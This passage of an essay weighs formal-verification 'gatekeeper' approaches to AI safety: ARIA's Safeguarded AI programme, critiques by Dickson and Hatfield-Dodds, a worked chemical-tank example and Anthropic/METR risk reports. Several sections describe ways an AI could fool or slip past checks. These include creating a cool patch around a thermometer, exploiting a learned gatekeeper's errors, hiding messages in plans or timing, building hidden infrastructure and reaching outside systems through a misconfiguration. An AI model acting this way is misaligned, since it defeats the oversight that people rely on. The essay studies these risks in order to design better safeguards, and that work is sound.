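The largest test of these ideas is a programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Nora Ammann, who directs it, set out its current plan in a thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

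Ammann lists control barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of evidence the programme's software should handle. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a function that falls on average as a system runs, which gives an upper bound on the probability that the system fails before it reaches its goal. One intended use is certifying a neural network that controls a power grid. A program could train a certificate for such a network even if nobody can write a stability proof by hand. The software would store each certificate with its environment model and return any counterexamples to the AI agents searching for a better one. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with AI agents as the learner. Ammann's reading list includes the paper on Lyapunov networks by Abate and colleagues.

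Ammann describes neural certificates as taking far less computation to check than to find. The experiments in earlier sections don't support this for neural certificates in general, though it is true of many proofs. Verifying a neural certificate could require checking millions of regions, and anyone rechecking the proof would have to check them all again.

The programme has changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have chosen no team, because it now expected ordinary AI models to soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million went to software tools instead. ARIA then dropped its second call for projects that control physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. It had hoped that developers might not make the riskiest models openly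 available, but concluded that this hope had proved wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The first round of physical projects continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing applications with industrial partners. But most of the new evidence from the programme will concern software, where the environment model can be exact. This evidence will therefore reveal little about γ, the model error that has been the main obstacle for robots.

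### The case against

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the gap between what a proof covers and what happens in the world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

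Dickson then argues that the most serious AI threats involve people and living things, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. When researchers mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

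Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so whether a chatbot's answer is misinformation depends on what a reader does with it later. A commenter on Dickson's post gives a more technical example, in which a program must never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, and a sequence of ordinary requests can trigger it. The programmer would have to know what the bug is to state this rule formally.

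Finally, a proof is about a design, so a buyer would need to inspect the machine closely, and keep inspecting it, to know that it matches the design.

Similar doubts predate the current proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dickson's objections are more pressing because they would apply even if the physics were final.

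### What the proponents reply

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that a guarantee covers only a model, but argues that the model needs to be sound rather than exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature never reaches 50, even if the model can't predict the exact value. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Dickson reads the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero, which fits some of Tegmark and Omohundro's language but not the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues.

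Ammann also limits the approach to areas where the science is well understood, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. The specification only needs to define which states the system must avoid, not capture human values. An AI could run for a limited time and then shut down unless the verifier approves it again. A monitor would compare the environment model's predictions with new measurements and hand control to a simpler backup controller when they differ.

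A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how far this narrowing can go. Dickson assumes that a proof of safety must predict what a new sequence would do to a human body. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to reject any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. It is possible to prove that a program obeys such a list, but the proof doesn't show that the sequences on the list are safe.

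Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, but declined to be a co-author. He objects that advocates use closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. He also considers it infeasible to build models that are both sound and useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes verified software built by AI but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

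The two sides mostly have different systems in mind, so it helps to apply the four conditions for trust to one system of each kind.

### An AI that heats a chemical tank

Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical tank that must never exceed 50°C. A thermometer measures the temperature directly. The tank warms by at most 3 degrees per minute, whatever the AI commands. Emergency cooling takes two minutes to work, and after that the temperature falls.

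During those two minutes the tank can warm by up to 6 degrees, so the backup can keep it safe from any starting temperature up to 44. The AI sends one command per minute, which can add 3 degrees before the next check. The gatekeeper can therefore let the AI act whenever the temperature is 41 or below, and must otherwise start the cooling. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the limit on its reading drops to 40.5.

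This proof doesn't refer to the AI. The guarantee would be the same if the AI had a trillion parameters or had been trained to cause an explosion. The difficulty of the proof depends on the tank and the backup, so it doesn't grow as AI systems become more capable.

The example also shows why soundness matters more than accuracy. If the engineers had used the tank's average warming rate, say 2 degrees per minute, they would have let the AI act at temperatures up to 44 degrees. A tank warming at 3 degrees per minute could then have reached 53 degrees.

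All four conditions can be met here. Checking the inequality takes one line of arithmetic, and existing verifiers can handle a plant with a few more variables. Engineers can derive the 3-degree limit, γ in this example, from the heater's power and confirm it with tests. The thermometer measures the quantity that safety depends on, although a hot spot far from it would violate the third condition. The gatekeeper keeps the temperature in the range the proof covers, but a worker who fills the tank with a different chemical could take the system outside that range.

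Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, the tank is guaranteed to stay safe only if it never warms faster than 3 degrees per minute, and a monitor tests that assumption while the plant runs.

A monitor still needs its own margin. Suppose a fault makes the tank warm at 4 degrees per minute, starting from 41. After one minute the thermometer reads 45, and the monitor starts the cooling. The tank warms by another 8 degrees, to 53, before the cooling takes effect. To keep the tank safe during this fault, the engineers would have to lower the limit from 41 to 38. So a monitor with a safe fallback extends the guarantee only to errors that the engineers allowed for in advance, and only if the sensors detect them.

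### An agent acting online

Suppose an AI agent has a web browser, an email account and a budget, and its task is to expand a small business. Its environment includes customers, competitors and other companies' software.

It is easy to write a sound model of this environment by assuming that any message may lead to any outcome. But a gatekeeper using this model would have to block every message, which would leave the agent unable to do anything useful. Allowing for the worst case in the tank reduced its operating range by 9 degrees. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt about useful sound models therefore seems right for the agent, although it is wrong for the tank.

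The other conditions fail too. The verifier has no definite region of states to search. The specification would need to cover harms like the unknown database bug. The record the gatekeeper reads may be the same whether an action is harmless or disastrous, as with the folder that may hold the only copy of someone's thesis. Each new web page can also put the agent in a situation that nobody modelled.

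The gatekeeper can still enforce narrower rules. It could limit spending to £100 a day, allow changes to only one folder, and permit emails only to approved addresses. We can prove that a program obeys these rules because they concern the agent's outputs and not what happens afterwards. The spending rule would limit the agent to £3,000 over 30 days, but a single email to an approved address could accept a contract that costs the business far more.

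A reader of Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under restrictions that allow formal proofs. Ammann answers such doubts by arguing that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that verified software and infrastructure would be harder for any AI to attack. This protection doesn't depend on controlling the attacker. The tank's gatekeeper would protect the tank from a stolen or malicious AI just as well as from the tank's own AI, provided the intruder couldn't get around the gatekeeper. However, in the comments on Dickson's post, another commenter pointed out that an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

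### When the AI learns or changes what the checker sees

Further training invalidates a certificate that covers one fixed controller. The tank's gatekeeper avoids this problem because it allows for every possible command.

A gatekeeper that relies on a learned score offers weaker protection than one that relies on a proof. Suppose it wrongly accepts, on average, one in a thousand dangerous actions proposed at random. If training rewards an AI for proposals that the gatekeeper accepts, the AI may learn to propose one of those wrongly accepted actions repeatedly. Conformal calibration does not prevent this, because the new proposals are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. A proof without exceptions rules out such errors as long as its assumptions hold.

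An AI may also influence the measurements. If it controls a stirrer as well as the heater, it could produce a cool patch around the thermometer, so that the reading is 40 while the rest of the tank is at 60. The AI may learn to stir this way without any intention to deceive, if training rewards output and a cool patch means fewer interruptions.

The fibre defect D describes this risk. An AI with more ways to act can reach more states, so D can grow even if the encoder and sensors stay the same. The engineers could prevent this by keeping the stirrer out of the AI's control, adding thermometers, or allowing for the worst possible stirring in the proof.

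The people who read an AI's answers are part of its environment, and the AI could hide a message in a plan that meets the specification. Ammann suggests accepting a plan only with a proof that no other plan meets the specification. The AI can then only give the plan or decline, so it can convey at most one bit. If 1,000 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about 10 bits. A commenter notes that the time or energy the AI uses could also carry a message, and that nobody knows how many bits are safe for a person to receive. The rule would also be very restrictive, because few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution.

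In situations unlike the training data, the strength of the guarantee depends on which parts of the system were learned. Strange proposals from the AI do not weaken the tank's guarantee, because the proof covers every command, but a learned encoder or latent model inside the gatekeeper would, because γ may be much larger in the new situation. Ammann wants people to be able to read and audit the environment model, with neural networks only in small parts of it. By that standard, the latent models on today's robots are a poor foundation, even though they can handle sweets and wax, which nobody has equations for.

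### What AI-written proofs change

Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs but expects it to help much less with models and specifications. The first half of this prediction has held up well, since a language model wrote the certificates in the work of Cao and colleagues.

AI therefore reduces the work needed to establish the first condition. It can search for certificates that are easier to verify, or divide a plant into parts that a verifier can handle separately. But the number of regions still grows exponentially for a trained network with hundreds of inputs.

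Suppose the tank's engineers estimate a 1% chance of an error in the proof, a 2% chance that the warming limit is wrong, a 1% chance that the thermometer reading doesn't reflect the tank's temperature, and a 3% chance that someone adds a chemical the model doesn't cover. If none of these happens, the tank is safe, so the probability of overheating is at most 7%. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the first risk, which leaves about 6%. To reduce the rest, the engineers would need to test the heater, move the thermometer or lock the inlet.

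Ammann proposes AI assistants that draft parts of an environment model and search for surprising consequences of a specification, but wants people to write and audit the final versions. Otherwise, a mistaken or misaligned AI could introduce an error into the assumptions, which the proof checker does not test. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them more carefully.

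### Proofs about a model's internals

Another approach is to prove something about the AI itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that analyzed a small neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the method the network had learned. A verification tool then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. This proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the network and the code always give the same answer.

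Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), instead proved lower limits on the accuracy of the networks themselves, which were small transformers that picked the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, but with four positions and 64 possible numbers there are already about 16.8 million lists. An explanation of how the network finds the largest number can replace most of those runs with a shorter argument. They found that a better explanation gave a tighter limit for a proof of a given length. The parts of the network they couldn't explain loosened the limit, because the proof has to assume the worst about each of them and those allowances add up.

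Later certificates of this general kind cover models about the size of GPT-2, but only on limited sets of inputs. If the method scaled, it could show that a model follows a particular procedure, which can't be shown with a gatekeeper. The method would still need a specification, and "does not deceive its user" is far harder to specify than "picks the largest number".

### What assurance rests on today

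Developers of the most advanced models currently rely on tests, monitoring and expert judgement. Some now assemble this evidence into something like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

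Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, assessments of the current ones and monitoring of their use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

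METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

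An argument that AI systems are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The tank's certificate would not weaken as models improve, but it applies only to the tank.

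Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" safety cases is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that outsiders could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass the test.

A certificate could supply one precise claim within a safety case. For the tank, the claim would be that no sequence of commands from the AI can push the temperature above 50°C. The safety case would list the assumptions behind this claim and give separate evidence for each: tests of the heater, a survey of temperatures around the tank, records from the monitor and trials of the emergency cooling. It would also need to explain why the AI can't bypass the gatekeeper.

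For a general agent, the most useful claims would probably concern containment, such as a proof that the software around the agent never opens a network connection. The installation would need checking too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which models gained access to other organisations' systems because a configuration error had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the internet. A correct proof about the intended configuration would not have prevented this. A containment proof also could not support the claim that a model has no undetected misalignment, so that claim would still depend on the kinds of evidence METR found inadequate.
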